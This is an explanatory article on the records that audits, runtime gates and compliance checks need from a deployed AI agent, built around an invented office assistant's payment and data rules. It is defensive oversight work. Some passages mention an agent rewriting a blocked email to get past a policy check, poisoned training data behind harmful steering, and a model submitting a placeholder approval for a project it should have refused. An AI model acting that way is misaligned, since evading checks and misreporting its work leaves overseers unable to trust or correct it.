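# What audits, gates and compliance checks need to observe in a deployed AI system

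## Audits, gates and compliance checks, and what each can see

A deployed AI system is a model in use together with everything that lets it act: its instructions, data sources, tools, the software that connects them, and the people who approve some of its actions. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and holds its records. An audit examines what the system did and judges it against stated rules or claims. A gate allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. A compliance check tests whether the system or its operator meets a legal or internal duty. Each ends in a verdict, and each needs certain information to reach it. For example, an auditor cannot determine whether a manager approved a payment from a log that omits approvals.

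Audits, gates and compliance checks have to get most of their information from the running system, because its design does not determine what it will do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes the behaviour of an AI agent (a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) as an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have an action type, an input and an output. The model picks each step as it goes, so two runs of the same task can differ in their steps, order and length. There is therefore no single behaviour to verify before deployment and then rely on.

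### An office assistant with four rules

In an invented example, an AI office assistant at a medium-sized firm reads customer records, sends email and makes payments. The firm has given it four rules.

- R1: no personal data goes to recipients off an approved list.
- R2: the assistant pays at most 5,000 euros to one recipient per day.
- R3: payments above 1,000 euros need prior approval by a named person.
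- R4: the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

Here, a rule is a condition that each run of the system either meets or violates. The four rules look alike in writing but depend on different facts. R1 depends on the wording of an email and the contents of a list. R2 depends on a running total that includes payments from other runs, so six payments of 900 euros to one supplier each satisfy R3 but together break R2. R3 depends on what a particular person did and whether they did it before the payment. R4 compares the time of revocation with the time of sending, which two different programs may have logged.

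### The parts of the system and the traces they leave

A run's record is the set of stored entries about it that an auditor, a gate or a checker can read. A field is one item in an entry, such as the amount of a payment. Each part of the office assistant can add to the record, and each can leave gaps in its own way.

| Part | In the office assistant | Trace it can leave | How the trace goes missing |
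|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model, hosted by an outside provider | Model requested, model that answered, settings, messages in and out | The operator stores no message text; the provider replaces the version |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets out the task and the rules | The text in force during the run | The operator edits the text and keeps no old copy |
| Retrieved data | Customer records, supplier details | Search query, identifiers of the documents returned | The documents change after the run |
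| Tools | Database query, email, payment | Name, arguments and result of each call | The log keeps the call and drops the arguments |
| Orchestrating software | The program that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls | Order of steps, retries, blocked attempts, handovers | The log keeps only the path that succeeded |
| Human approver | The finance manager who signs off large payments | Who approved what, and when | The approval happens by phone or in a chat |

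Much of this already has standard names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring, has a *Gen AI* list with fields for the model requested and the model that responded ("gpt-4-0613" may answer a request for "gpt-4"), system instructions, retrieved documents, tool arguments and results, and the agent's version. The list has no field for a human approval, so an operator who adopts it unchanged would capture the payment that R3 is about but miss the approval, unless another log includes it.

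A standard log field can also stay empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which defines the log entry for one call to a model, makes the input text, output text, system instructions and tool definitions opt-in. The page warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a fair reason for caution. But an operator who keeps the default settings may see that a call took place and how many tokens it used, but not the text. For retrieved documents, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score. If someone corrects a retrieved customer file the next day, the identifier leads an auditor to text the model never received.

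Tools, unlike the other parts, often leave a record at both ends. The assistant's software logs its call to the email tool, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing message passes through, logs what it delivered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching case in which a firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent emails a document outside the firm. An authorization server issues and logs these permissions. The agent emails an attachment to a press address after a user confirms in its chat window. The agent's log records the confirmation and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the server's log contains no permission covering the email. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. Someone who read only the agent's log could easily have mistaken the confirmation for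 the approval. The office assistant has the same weakness under R3, because a "yes" typed by whoever is using the assistant is not approval by the finance manager.

Audits also need records from the orchestrating software, because these can show actions that were attempted but blocked. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message, and gets human approval on the second attempt. A log of just the final email and its approval would show nothing wrong. Only the blocked first attempt raises the question of whether the agent was trying to get around the policy. Where several agents hand work to each other, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping their audit trails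 coherent.

Some of these traces last for months and some for less than a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose an order in which evidence about an AI system decays. The values a model computes while answering are held in processor memory and overwritten within or between requests. The full text the model received usually disappears with the request unless the operator logs it. Logs survive if someone turned logging on. The model's weights and training data last longest, but the provider normally holds them, and the firm that first notices the harm often can't get access. The operator therefore has to choose what to keep before it knows what questions it will need to answer.

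### What each function decides, and when

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit broadly, as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and includes assessments of fairness, security and performance at any point in a system's life. The audits that matter for R1 to R4 are narrower. They reconstruct what the system did and give a verdict on each rule. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts: the run complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the record. A rule is undecidable when the record lacks the necessary information, so a more skilled auditor could not settle it from the same record. For example, if the approval log for a payment of 1,400 euros gives the manager's name but no time, the approval may have come before or after the payment, and R3 stays undecidable until another record supplies the time.

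Auditors usually have to judge many actions at once, which makes a claim of compliance harder to support than to contradict. If a firm claims that every payment above 1,000 euros in March had prior approval, then on Zhao's definition one authenticated payment without approval contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires approval for every such payment and evidence that the record includes them all. An audit can take weeks, which is its great advantage over a gate, but it cannot add a field that nobody captured. A mistaken finding of compliance leaves the violation uncorrected and the firm falsely reassured, while a mistaken finding of violation may seriously harm an employee or a supplier.

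A gate has far less time, because it must decide before the action happens, using the details of that action and whatever information it has about the run so far. The history matters because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but sending an external email after reading confidential records may be a leak. They also explain that an instruction in the prompt does not count as a gate, because telling the model never to pay without approval makes such payments less likely but does not stop the model from making one.

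A miss is a violating action that the gate allows, and a false block is a compliant action that it stops. A miss under R3 means that money has left the account. A false block delays a supplier's payment, and enough of them will tempt the firm to switch the gate off. Even when information is missing, the payment either goes out or does not, so many gates can also hold an action for a person to review.

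Nian and colleagues report results for one gate of this kind, Aegis, which intercepts an agent's tool calls and allows, blocks or holds each one. It stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the gate seems fast enough to answer the concern that gates are too slow. The attack result is weaker evidence, because 48 chosen cases do not establish a miss rate of zero in ordinary use. The false-alarm rate is also limited evidence, because harmless database reads and file requests are easier to clear than a borderline email under R1.

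A compliance check tests whether a duty has been met, and that duty may concern what the system or its operator is able to do as well as what happened in any run. One such duty, in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, is that a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. According to Zhao, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. A checker can confirm that a system meets this duty by inspecting its logging functions and documentation, without examining any individual run. Some checks happen once, such as the conformity assessment a high-risk system needs before it goes on the EU market. Verma and colleagues explain that in certain cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, does this assessment by examining the technical documentation and development procedures.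 Other checks recur every quarter or run continuously. If a check wrongly passes a system, the operator is in breach without knowing it, while a wrong fail delays a lawful system or forces a needless redesign.

A system can pass such a check and still lack the records an auditor needs. Article 12 calls for logs but, as Zhao notes, does not specify which records settle a given claim. The office assistant could log thousands of events a day, and an auditor could still be unable to decide R3 for any of them.

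Audits, gates and compliance checks also use records that become available at different times. Zhao separates the configuration declared before a run, the steps logged so far during it, and the record of the finished run. Before a payment of 1,400 euros, a gate has the proposed amount, the recipient, the approvals given so far and, if someone has connected it to the payment history, the day's total. It does not have the bank's confirmation, because the bank has not yet acted. An auditor can have all of this plus the confirmation, complaints and anything else that surfaced later. A compliance checker may look first at the configuration, which can show that the firm set up an approval step for large payments, but the checker needs the run record to see whether anyone used that step on a given day.

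### Levels of access

Researchers who study audits by outsiders use a different scale for access, based on how far an auditor can get into the model. The usual definitions come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, which are its weights and the intermediate values it computes between input and output. The auditor might see some of those values, or the probabilities from which the model draws its next word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it on new examples. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details, internal test results and, in its fuller forms, help from the developer's staff.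 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, keep the black, grey and white levels and treat information about the model and the time allowed for testing separately. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets black-box access as the minimum, Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, find that the answer varies with the task.

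Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in a second sense, for an investigator who has the logs, prompts, retrieval store, tool traces and orchestration settings but no access to model internals. A firm that runs someone else's model is normally in this position. On Casper and colleagues' scale, the same firm has black-box access to the model plus a good deal of outside-the-box information. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore give an auditor either word probabilities or an approval log without the other, and only the approval log is useful for R3. From here on, "grey-box" means partial access to model internals, and "deployment records" means the material in the second sense.

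### Why these needs differ from interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. An auditor can check compliance with rules like the office assistant's without it, even though nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a given answer. To establish that the assistant paid 1,400 euros without approval, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, and an approval log that is complete for the period before the payment. The computation that led the model to propose the payment is not part of R3, and even a perfect account of it would not show whether the finance manager had signed.

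A 2026 article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that explaining how a sensitive answer came about "does not require full model interpretability". It calls instead for a way to reconstruct who asked, what data the system used and which controls were in force. In its example, an internal assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay for an employee who has no right to the figures. The failure is in authorization, not in the model's reasoning. The article is an opinion piece and presents no tests, though its central point follows from the way such rules are written. Nian and colleagues take a similar position from the technical side, arguing that systems should record the actions a policy covers, such as tool calls and approvals, and "not every latent model state". Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, take the opposite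 view and call interpretability a "governance prerequisite", but they concede that its methods are resource-intensive and do not yet scale to the largest models.

R1 is the hardest of the four rules for this argument, because deciding what counts as "personal data" means judging meaning. Zhao lists rules of this sort, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information, among those that a check of the records cannot settle. But the difficulty is in interpreting the email, for a person as much as for a program. Knowing which of the model's internal values were active when it wrote the sentence would not settle whether a job title plus a postcode identifies a customer.

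Finding the cause of an incident can require access that the deployer lacks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorized transaction. The firm can use its deployment records to retrace the transaction and show that the policy checks ran as configured, but it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model itself. The provider, which holds the weights and the training data, traces the steering to poisoned examples in the data used to adapt the model.

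## How to specify the information a function needs

An information requirement is a written statement of what a deployed system must supply so that an auditor, a gate or a compliance checker can reach a particular verdict. Its author starts from the verdict and works back to the fields. The steps, in order, are these:

1. State the verdict: the rule, its version, and the answers a checker may give.
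2. Fix when the verdict is due.
3. Break the rule into conditions that are each true or false of a run.
4. List the fields that each condition needs.
5. Name the source of each field, and the source that prevails when two disagree.
6. Set the tolerated error and delay, how long the operator keeps each field, and who may read it.
7. Say what happens when a field is missing.
8. Name the test that will show that the system meets the requirement.

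The procedure is the same whether the rule comes from the firm's own policy, a contract or a law. The deadline comes early in the procedure because it affects which fields are needed. An auditor judging R3 (payments above 1,000 euros need prior approval by a named person) compares the time of approval with the time of payment. A gate decides before the payment is made, so it has no payment time and only has to check that an approval exists. But it needs a live view of the approvals, because a copy that arrives overnight, though sufficient for a monthly audit, would be out of date.

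### Conditions, fields and sources

Some conditions need a person's judgement, and whoever writes the specification should identify them before listing any fields. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) examined the 84 clauses on transmitting health information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health-insurance law. They separated objective conditions, which a program can settle from logs or by calculation, from subjective ones. For instance, a hospital may send a dead patient's information to the police if it believes the death was suspicious. A log can show that the hospital sent the information, but no program can determine what the hospital believed. Garg and colleagues estimated that a program could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. In the other 43, about half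 the total, people would have to settle more than a fifth of the conditions. For each subjective condition, the specification should ask for the judgement itself, who made it and when.

Replacing a subjective condition with an objective one can change the rule. Garg and colleagues assume that senders tag each message with the kinds of personal information it carries, and they note that a tag may not match the content. If the office assistant's firm replaced "contains personal data" in R1 with "carries the personal-data tag", a program could decide the rule from the record. But an untagged email containing a customer's home address would comply with the new version and violate R1. If the firm uses the tag anyway, it should state this in the requirement and also require people to read a sample of untagged emails.

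General lists of fields are useful reminders in step 4. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", a chain from source data to the effect of an action, with minimum fields at each stage. A general list cannot show that a particular rule is decidable, because the people who compiled the list did not know the rule.

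*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a study of software that takes over project reviews inside companies, gives a usable specification for sources. Each fact that matters to a decision gets an authoritative source, a form the reviewer can read, a version, and a way to handle conflicting observations. In the office assistant example, the assistant's own log records the payment amount it requested, while the payment service records the amount sent. If the two differ, the payment service's record should take precedence because it is closer to the actual transfer and does not come from the system under examination.

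### The sufficiency test

Once there is a draft list of fields, the author needs a way to tell whether it is enough. Let X be the set of runs the system could produce. For a run x, let V(x) be the verdict that someone who knew everything about the run would give, and rec(x) the record that the run leaves. The record is sufficient for the rule if and only if:

for all x and y in X, if rec(x) = rec(y), then V(x) = V(y).

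In words, no two runs with different verdicts leave the same record. If two such runs did, a reader with only the record would have to treat them alike, and so would either misjudge at least one or be unable to decide. Otherwise, each possible record corresponds to only one verdict, so in principle a table could list the right verdict for every record. The test is therefore met exactly when a correct method of judging from the record exists, but it does not show how much work that method takes.

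The author tests a draft specification by trying to invent two runs that match in every recorded field but differ in verdict. One such pair proves the record insufficient, but proving it sufficient requires ruling out every possible pair.

Canale reports such a pair, two versions of an invented project with identical text in all 26 of their Word documents. A supplier's due-diligence status, which appears only in a separate data file, differs between the versions and changes the correct decision from approval to rework. No model that reads only the Word documents can get both versions right, however capable it is, and Canale points out that the same is true of a human reviewer. Access to the data file would solve the problem.

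The answer also depends on which runs belong in X. Suppose the payment service refuses every payment above 1,000 euros that lacks a valid approval. Then no run can violate R3, so even an empty record passes the test. But the requirement then depends entirely on the service refusing those payments, so the author has to state that as an assumption, and somebody has to check it.

### Its descent from control theory

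A gate has to allow or block actions based only on the events it can observe. Control engineers have studied the same problem in discrete-event systems, which move from state to state through separate events, such as a valve opening, and whose sensors detect only some of those events. Lin and Wonham, in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988), considered a controller that can enable or disable certain events but must act on the observable ones alone, and worked out when a suitable controller exists. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) describes the issue as whether the imperfect information is enough to realise the controller.

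*Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath and colleagues, 1995) is about detecting faults, which is closer to an audit. According to *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018), the practical background was car exhaust systems at Ford and heating plants at Johnson Controls, which had few sensors. The first example was a heating system with a flow sensor and a pump pressure sensor, from which engineers had to infer faults such as a valve stuck open.

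Under the 1995 definition, a fault is diagnosable if it can always be detected with certainty within a bounded number of events. Formally, there is a number n such that, for every sequence s ending in the fault and every continuation t of at least n events, every sequence the system could produce with the same observable part as s followed by t also contains the fault. A fault is not diagnosable if a sequence without it has the same observable part as a sequence that continues indefinitely after it. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) still tests for such pairs. If "violation" replaces "fault" and "record" replaces "observable part", the definition becomes the sufficiency test with the added requirement that the violation be detectable within n events.

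The deadline is worth keeping in the specification. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes a small system in which a sign of an error always appears eventually, but with no fixed limit on the wait. An unapproved payment could be similar, in that the finance manager may well notice it on a bank statement one day, but an audit due in April can't wait for that.

Lafortune and colleagues recount that in the early 2000s researchers found an efficient way for a program to apply the test by searching for bad pairs. The program runs two copies of a finite model of the system side by side, one with the fault and one without, and keeps them matched on everything observable. Nobody has a faithful finite model of a language model writing emails, but R3 concerns only the path from payment request to approval to payment, which has few enough states to model.

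*Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) covers several observers who each see part of the events and report a conclusion, and a fixed rule combines their conclusions. No algorithm can determine in general whether such observers can always reach the right verdict. So it is safer to combine the approval and payment entries and judge them as one record than to ask two departments for separate opinions.

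### One missing field

The test also precisely defines the three verdicts that Nian and colleagues allow. A checker can return "comply" if every run that could have left the record complied with the rule, and "violate" if every such run violated it. If some complied and others did not, the rule is undecidable from the record.

Their Proposition 1, which concerns the record's format, is that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is absent from the entries for every step that could help decide it. For R3, those steps are approvals and payments. The proposition follows from the definition of a decidable rule, which is that the recovered fields must include every required one. Nian and colleagues rightly call this "not a deep result", but its practical consequence is easy to overlook. If the format has no place for an approver, a firm can log a million payments in full detail and still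 be unable to show that any of the large ones complied with R3.

A record can pass the proposition's check and still be insufficient. If a log has an approval time for Monday's payment but none for Tuesday's, every required field appears somewhere in it, yet it doesn't show whether Tuesday's payment complied. The proposition is also too strict in some cases. If the approval log is complete and has no entries for March, a payment of 1,400 euros in March violated R3, which can be determined without a link or an approver's name. The proposition works well as a quick check of a format, but the test of pairs is a better guide to what can be decided from a given record.

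Nian and colleagues turn the third verdict into a measure, the structural policy decidability rate. It is the number of rules that come out as "comply" or "violate", divided by the number of rules. It applies only to structural rules, those a machine can check, so R1 stays out. A record that settles R2 and R4 but not R3 scores two out of three. (Their other measures concern other parts of an audit, among them how much of a run the record covers, who was responsible for an action and how well the record is protected against changes.)

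The rate gives a rule about large payments the same weight as a rule about file names. It is also easy to inflate: the firm could raise its score from two thirds to one by deleting R3 from the list, and an empty list scores one by convention. Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on what score is good enough, so anyone writing a requirement should name the rules that must be decidable and treat the percentage as a summary.

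### When a field is missing in operation

Even in a well-designed format, an entry can arrive late or blank, so the requirement must specify in advance how to handle this. Garg and colleagues designed a procedure for incomplete logs. It treats each basic statement about a run as true, false or unknown, settles as much of the policy as the log allows, and returns a residual policy containing only what remains. When more of the log arrives, the checker applies the residual policy to it. They proved that the procedure always finishes and that the residual policy gives the same answer as the original on any later extension of the log. For a payment at 11:00 with a named approver and no approval time, the residual policy for R3 would be "the approval came before 11:00". This is more useful to an auditor than "undecidable" because it identifies the record to ask for next.

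People may also be tempted to fill the gap with a favourable guess. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) distinguishes strong compliance, where the record fits the prescribed process as it stands, from conditional compliance, where it fits only if something is assumed about the missing data. For example, a large payment with no approval entry is conditionally compliant if it would comply on the assumption that the manager approved it by phone. If the manager did not approve it, the payment is a violation, so under the requirement it should not count as compliant until another record shows the approval.

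A gate has to work with the current log, but it can hold the action. The obstruction that Canale describes applies only when two cases the gate can't tell apart have no acceptable answer in common. If "ask for the missing document" is acceptable in both, the gate can safely give that answer. It must not approve by default. In one of Canale's test runs, a model that had to finish a review submitted a placeholder approval for a project that should have been refused because its network addresses overlapped.

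### R3 worked through

R3 needs five fields. The amount determines whether the rule applies. The approver's identity shows whether the right person approved, and the times of the approval and the payment show whether the approval came first. The fifth field, a link from the approval to the payment, is the easiest to forget because a log that shows an approval shortly before a payment looks complete without it. The two runs below differ only in what the finance manager approved.

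| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | The manager approves a payment of 1,400 euros to a supplier | The manager approves a payment of 2,600 euros to a different supplier, who then withdraws the invoice |
| 11:00 | The assistant pays the 1,400 euros | The assistant pays 1,400 euros that nobody approved |
| Record without the link | Approval by finance manager, 10:30; payment of 1,400 euros, 11:00 | Approval by finance manager, 10:30; payment of 1,400 euros, 11:00 |
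| Record with the link | Approval of request 7041; payment of request 7041 | Approval of request 7038; payment of request 7041 |
| True verdict | Comply | Violate |

Without a link between the two entries, the runs produce identical records but call for different verdicts, so the record doesn't contain enough information to determine the verdict. Adding a request number to both entries distinguishes the runs.

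The author should then look for a case that defeats the improved version in the same way. Suppose the manager approves request 7041 at 1,400 euros, and somebody changes the amount to 4,100 euros before the assistant pays. The record shows that request 7041 was approved and paid, as it would if the manager had approved 4,100 euros. The request number therefore has to stand for a fixed recipient and amount, which the firm can arrange by having the payment service issue a new number whenever either changes.

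Clock error creates a third pair. If the clocks in the approval system and the payment service can each be wrong by up to one second, an approval stamped one second before a payment may have come after it. The two errors can add up to two seconds, so the order is certain only when the stamps are more than two seconds apart. The sufficiency test therefore includes the tolerated error from step 6.

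### Asking for too much

The same test shows which fields a requirement does not need. The author deletes a field and checks whether any two runs with different verdicts have become indistinguishable. If none have, the field can be left out. R3 does not need the text of the conversation, the contents of the invoice or the manager's location.

Information the function does not need should be left out, because keeping it creates risks. Conversations and invoices contain personal and commercial information, an intruder could steal any stored copy, and giving more people access creates more chances for misuse. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive audit records can conflict with the data-minimisation principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, among other remedies, but do not establish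 which of these would keep a record good enough for an audit.

The counterpart to this concern in control theory is opacity. Lafortune and colleagues call a system opaque if every run that involves a secret looks the same to an outside observer as some run that does not, which they compare to plausible deniability. A good record for R3 would meet both standards by letting an auditor tell approved payments from unapproved ones without revealing whether a payment was for an employee's medical treatment or for office chairs. The request number makes this possible, since an auditor can use it to match approvals to payments without seeing who received the money. R2 requires the auditor to tell recipients apart, but a fixed code for each recipient is enough to add up the day's total. Proving that a record keeps a secret is harder than proving that it reveals a violation, since Lafortune and colleagues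 report that no efficient general method exists for the strong form of opacity.

A field that is not needed for R3 may still be needed for another purpose, such as deciding R1, confirming that an entry is genuine, or tracing the cause of an incident. Each purpose should have its own requirement, with its own retention period and readers. Possible future use is a weak reason to keep every conversation for years, although investigators who have dealt with an unforeseen incident will see some merit in it.

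### Asking for it too rigidly

A requirement can name the right fields and still reject good evidence because its format is too strict. Canale tested three language models on 300 invented company projects, each of which went through five or six reviews. For every review, the model had to submit a decision, findings, required actions and an authorization indicator, and quote the evidence for its findings. To pass, the quotations had to match the source record exactly.

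Of 5,094 reviews, 690 failed on evidence. Canale rescored these under a declared looser rule, which accepted the relevant fields and values from a single source object even if they were in a different order or a number had an equivalent format. The rule did not repair quotations or combine values from different objects. It accepted 159 of the failed reviews (23%): 69 from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 38 from GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

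| Model | Reviews passed, exact rule | Reviews passed, looser rule | Projects with every review passed, exact rule | Projects with every review passed, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,609 of 1,694 | 1,678 of 1,694 | 230 of 299 | 284 of 299 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,416 of 1,700 | 1,454 of 1,700 | 127 of 300 | 144 of 300 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 1,261 of 1,700 | 1,313 of 1,700 | 74 of 300 | 85 of 300 |

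In one of the failed reviews, Gemini correctly found that a project lacked a required gateway and sent it back for rework. The review failed because Gemini quoted the two relevant values correctly but in the reverse of their order in the source. Of the 26 rejected DeepSeek entries that cited data files, 25 were literal rows from those files, rejected because the exact rule did not accept that kind of source.

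These counts show that a format rule can reject accurate quotations, but not that the 159 quotations supported the findings they accompanied. The looser rule compared only fields and values, and no expert judged the reasoning. Canale also devised it after the original runs. The other 531 failures include excerpts that left out a decisive field, so some of the exact rule's rejections were correct. The share of failures that the looser rule accepts may also differ in other cases. It accepted 69 of Gemini's 85 evidence failures in the main study, but only four of ten when Canale repeated 15 of the projects. Because the projects were synthetic and models chose the quotations used as evidence, the figures can't be used to estimate how often a format rule would reject genuine entries in a company's logs.

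For R3, it makes sense to be strict about meaning and flexible about presentation. "1400 EUR" and "1,400.00 euros" should count as the same amount, but an approver's name from one entry and an approval time from another should not count as an approval, even if they fit the template. Canale proposes an acceptance test that catches both kinds of error by checking that the finding changes when a material fact changes, but not when only the order of the fields does.

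### A completed requirement for R3

The deadlines, retention period and tolerances below are choices for the invented firm.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rule | R3, version 1: the assistant makes no payment above 1,000 euros unless the finance manager has approved that payment beforehand |
| Verdict | For each payment: comply, violate or undecidable |
| When due | Gate: before the payment service releases the money. Audit: by the tenth working day of the following month |
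| Conditions | (a) The amount is above 1,000 euros; (b) an approval exists for this request; (c) the approver is the finance manager; (d) the approval came before the payment. If (a) is false, the payment complies |
| Amount | From the payment service, in euros, as sent; for the gate, as about to be sent |
| Payment time | From the payment service, at release; audit only |
| Approver | From the approval system, using the signed-in account; a "yes" in the chat window does not count |
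| Approval time | From the approval system |
| Link | A request number from the payment service, present on both entries; any change of recipient or amount creates a new number |
| Conflicting sources | The payment service prevails over the assistant's log; the auditor notes the difference |
| Tolerated error | Amounts exact to the cent; each clock within one second of true time. If the two stamps are two seconds apart or less, condition (d) is undecidable |
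| Tolerated delay | The gate reads approvals live and answers within two seconds; entries reach the audit store within an hour |
| Retention | Two years, then deletion, unless a dispute is open or the law requires longer |
| Readers | The gate and the internal auditor; the assistant can neither read nor change the audit store |
| Missing field | Gate: hold the payment and ask the finance manager, with no default approval. Audit: return "undecidable" and name the missing field, unless the available fields already settle the verdict |
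| Left out | Conversation text, invoice contents, recipient's name, model internals |
| Test | Before launch and after every change, staff submit trial payments: one properly approved, one unapproved, one with an approval for another request, one approved late, one approved by the wrong person, one altered after approval, one of exactly 1,000 euros, and one with the approval time removed. The gate must release or hold each one correctly. To test the audit verdicts, staff also prepare a sample record for each case, including payments that a working gate would have held. Each record must produce the expected verdict, and reordering the fields must change none of them |

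## What a gate needs before it allows or blocks an action

Kaptein and colleagues describe each policy that a gate applies as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = the probability that carrying out s\* violates the policy

A is the agent's identity, P is its path so far, s\* is the proposed action with its arguments, and Σ is a store of facts that all the organisation's agents share. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. An auditor can then reproduce the gate's decision by rerunning the function on the recorded inputs.

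| Input | For the office assistant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The tool, the recipient, the amount, the text of the email | The gate cannot tell a payment of 20 euros from one of 20,000 |
| Path so far | Customer records read, approvals given, earlier attempts in this run | Under R3, an approved payment looks like an unapproved one |
| Shared state | The day's total for each recipient over all runs, the approved list, revocations | Under R2, a second run starts again from zero |
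| Identity and authority | The agent, the user it acts for, the source of the request | Under R4, the gate cannot tell whose revocation applies |

A gate decides before the action has a result, so it cannot check a rule about results, such as "the supplier must receive the money the same day". An audit has to check such rules afterwards.

It is easy to specify the identity input too narrowly. In Kaptein and colleagues' function, A describes the agent by its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools, plus a code computed from its definition that changes if anyone alters the definition. The function has no separate input for the person the agent is working for, although R4 depends on that person. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called FORGE that gathers facts about identity separately from facts about the action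 and the history. FORGE gets the requester's identity and roles by validating credentials, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of who made the request.

Many policies need only a few running values from the history, such as a total or a yes/no flag, and Kaptein and colleagues recommend updating these at each step instead of rereading the whole path. FORGE keeps a fuller record, a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each later event. Suppose one agent reads a confidential customer file while another emails a price list to a supplier. A log sorted by time shows only that the file was read before the email was sent. The graph shows that the file could not have influenced the email, so the gate can allow it. The benefit is smaller within a single conversation, because FORGE treats each model output as dependent on every message the model received. The gate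 may block a harmless action if the graph contains an unnecessary link, and it can miss a violation if the graph lacks a link.

### Why a permission list cannot enforce R2

A permission list specifies which types of action an agent may take. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, it is a policy function that returns 0 if the action type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. The function ignores the path, the arguments and the shared state.

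In the earlier example of six 900-euro payments to one supplier, the first complies with R2's daily limit of 5,000 euros and the sixth breaks it. Both come from the same agent and have the same type, so the list must allow both or block both. With this list, the firm can only permit all payments or forbid all of them.

A cap on each payment doesn't solve the problem. However low it is, enough payments below it will add up to more than 5,000 euros, unless something also counts the payments.

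### What blocking can enforce

No gate can enforce every rule, however much it can observe. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) starts from Schneider's (2000) result that a monitor whose only power is to stop a run can enforce only safety properties. A safety property, in this sense, is a rule for which every violation happens at a definite step and can't be undone by anything that follows. Formally, every violating run has a number n such that all runs with the same first n steps also violate the rule. R2 is a safety property because once the sixth payment has gone out, no later event can make the day's total comply with the rule.

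Ray adapts this to agents whose actions cannot be undone. The gate skips a blocked action and the agent carries on. To enforce a rule, the gate must meet two demands: no run that passes through it breaks the rule, and it never interferes with a run that would have complied. Theorem 1 states that a gate can do this if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise, from its memory and the facts supplied to it, whether the actions so far plus the proposed one are still an acceptable beginning. (The rule must also permit at least one run.)

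If a rule is a safety property, every violation happens at a definite step, and the gate can block that step. If the rule is not a safety property, there is some violating run that, after each step, could still be continued in a way that complies. A gate that never interferes with compliant runs has to allow every step of that run, so it allows the whole violation.

R2 needs one counter per recipient per day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate adds the amount to the counter's current value. If the sum is at most 5,000 euros, the gate allows the payment and stores the new total. Otherwise it blocks the payment and leaves the counter unchanged. For example, five payments of 900 euros bring the counter to 4,500. A sixth would bring it to 5,400, so the gate blocks it, but a later payment of 500 euros can still go through.

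The requirement should state the conditions under which this works. Ray assumes a trusted clock that attaches the day to each payment. If the assistant supplied the date, a wrong date would start a new counter. All runs must also share one counter, and the gate must check and update it as a single operation. Otherwise the gate could read 4,500 euros for two runs at once, approve a payment of 400 for each, and bring the total to 5,300. Kaptein and colleagues report this kind of weakness in their own reference implementation, whose shared state takes time to become consistent and may miss violations when many agents act at once.

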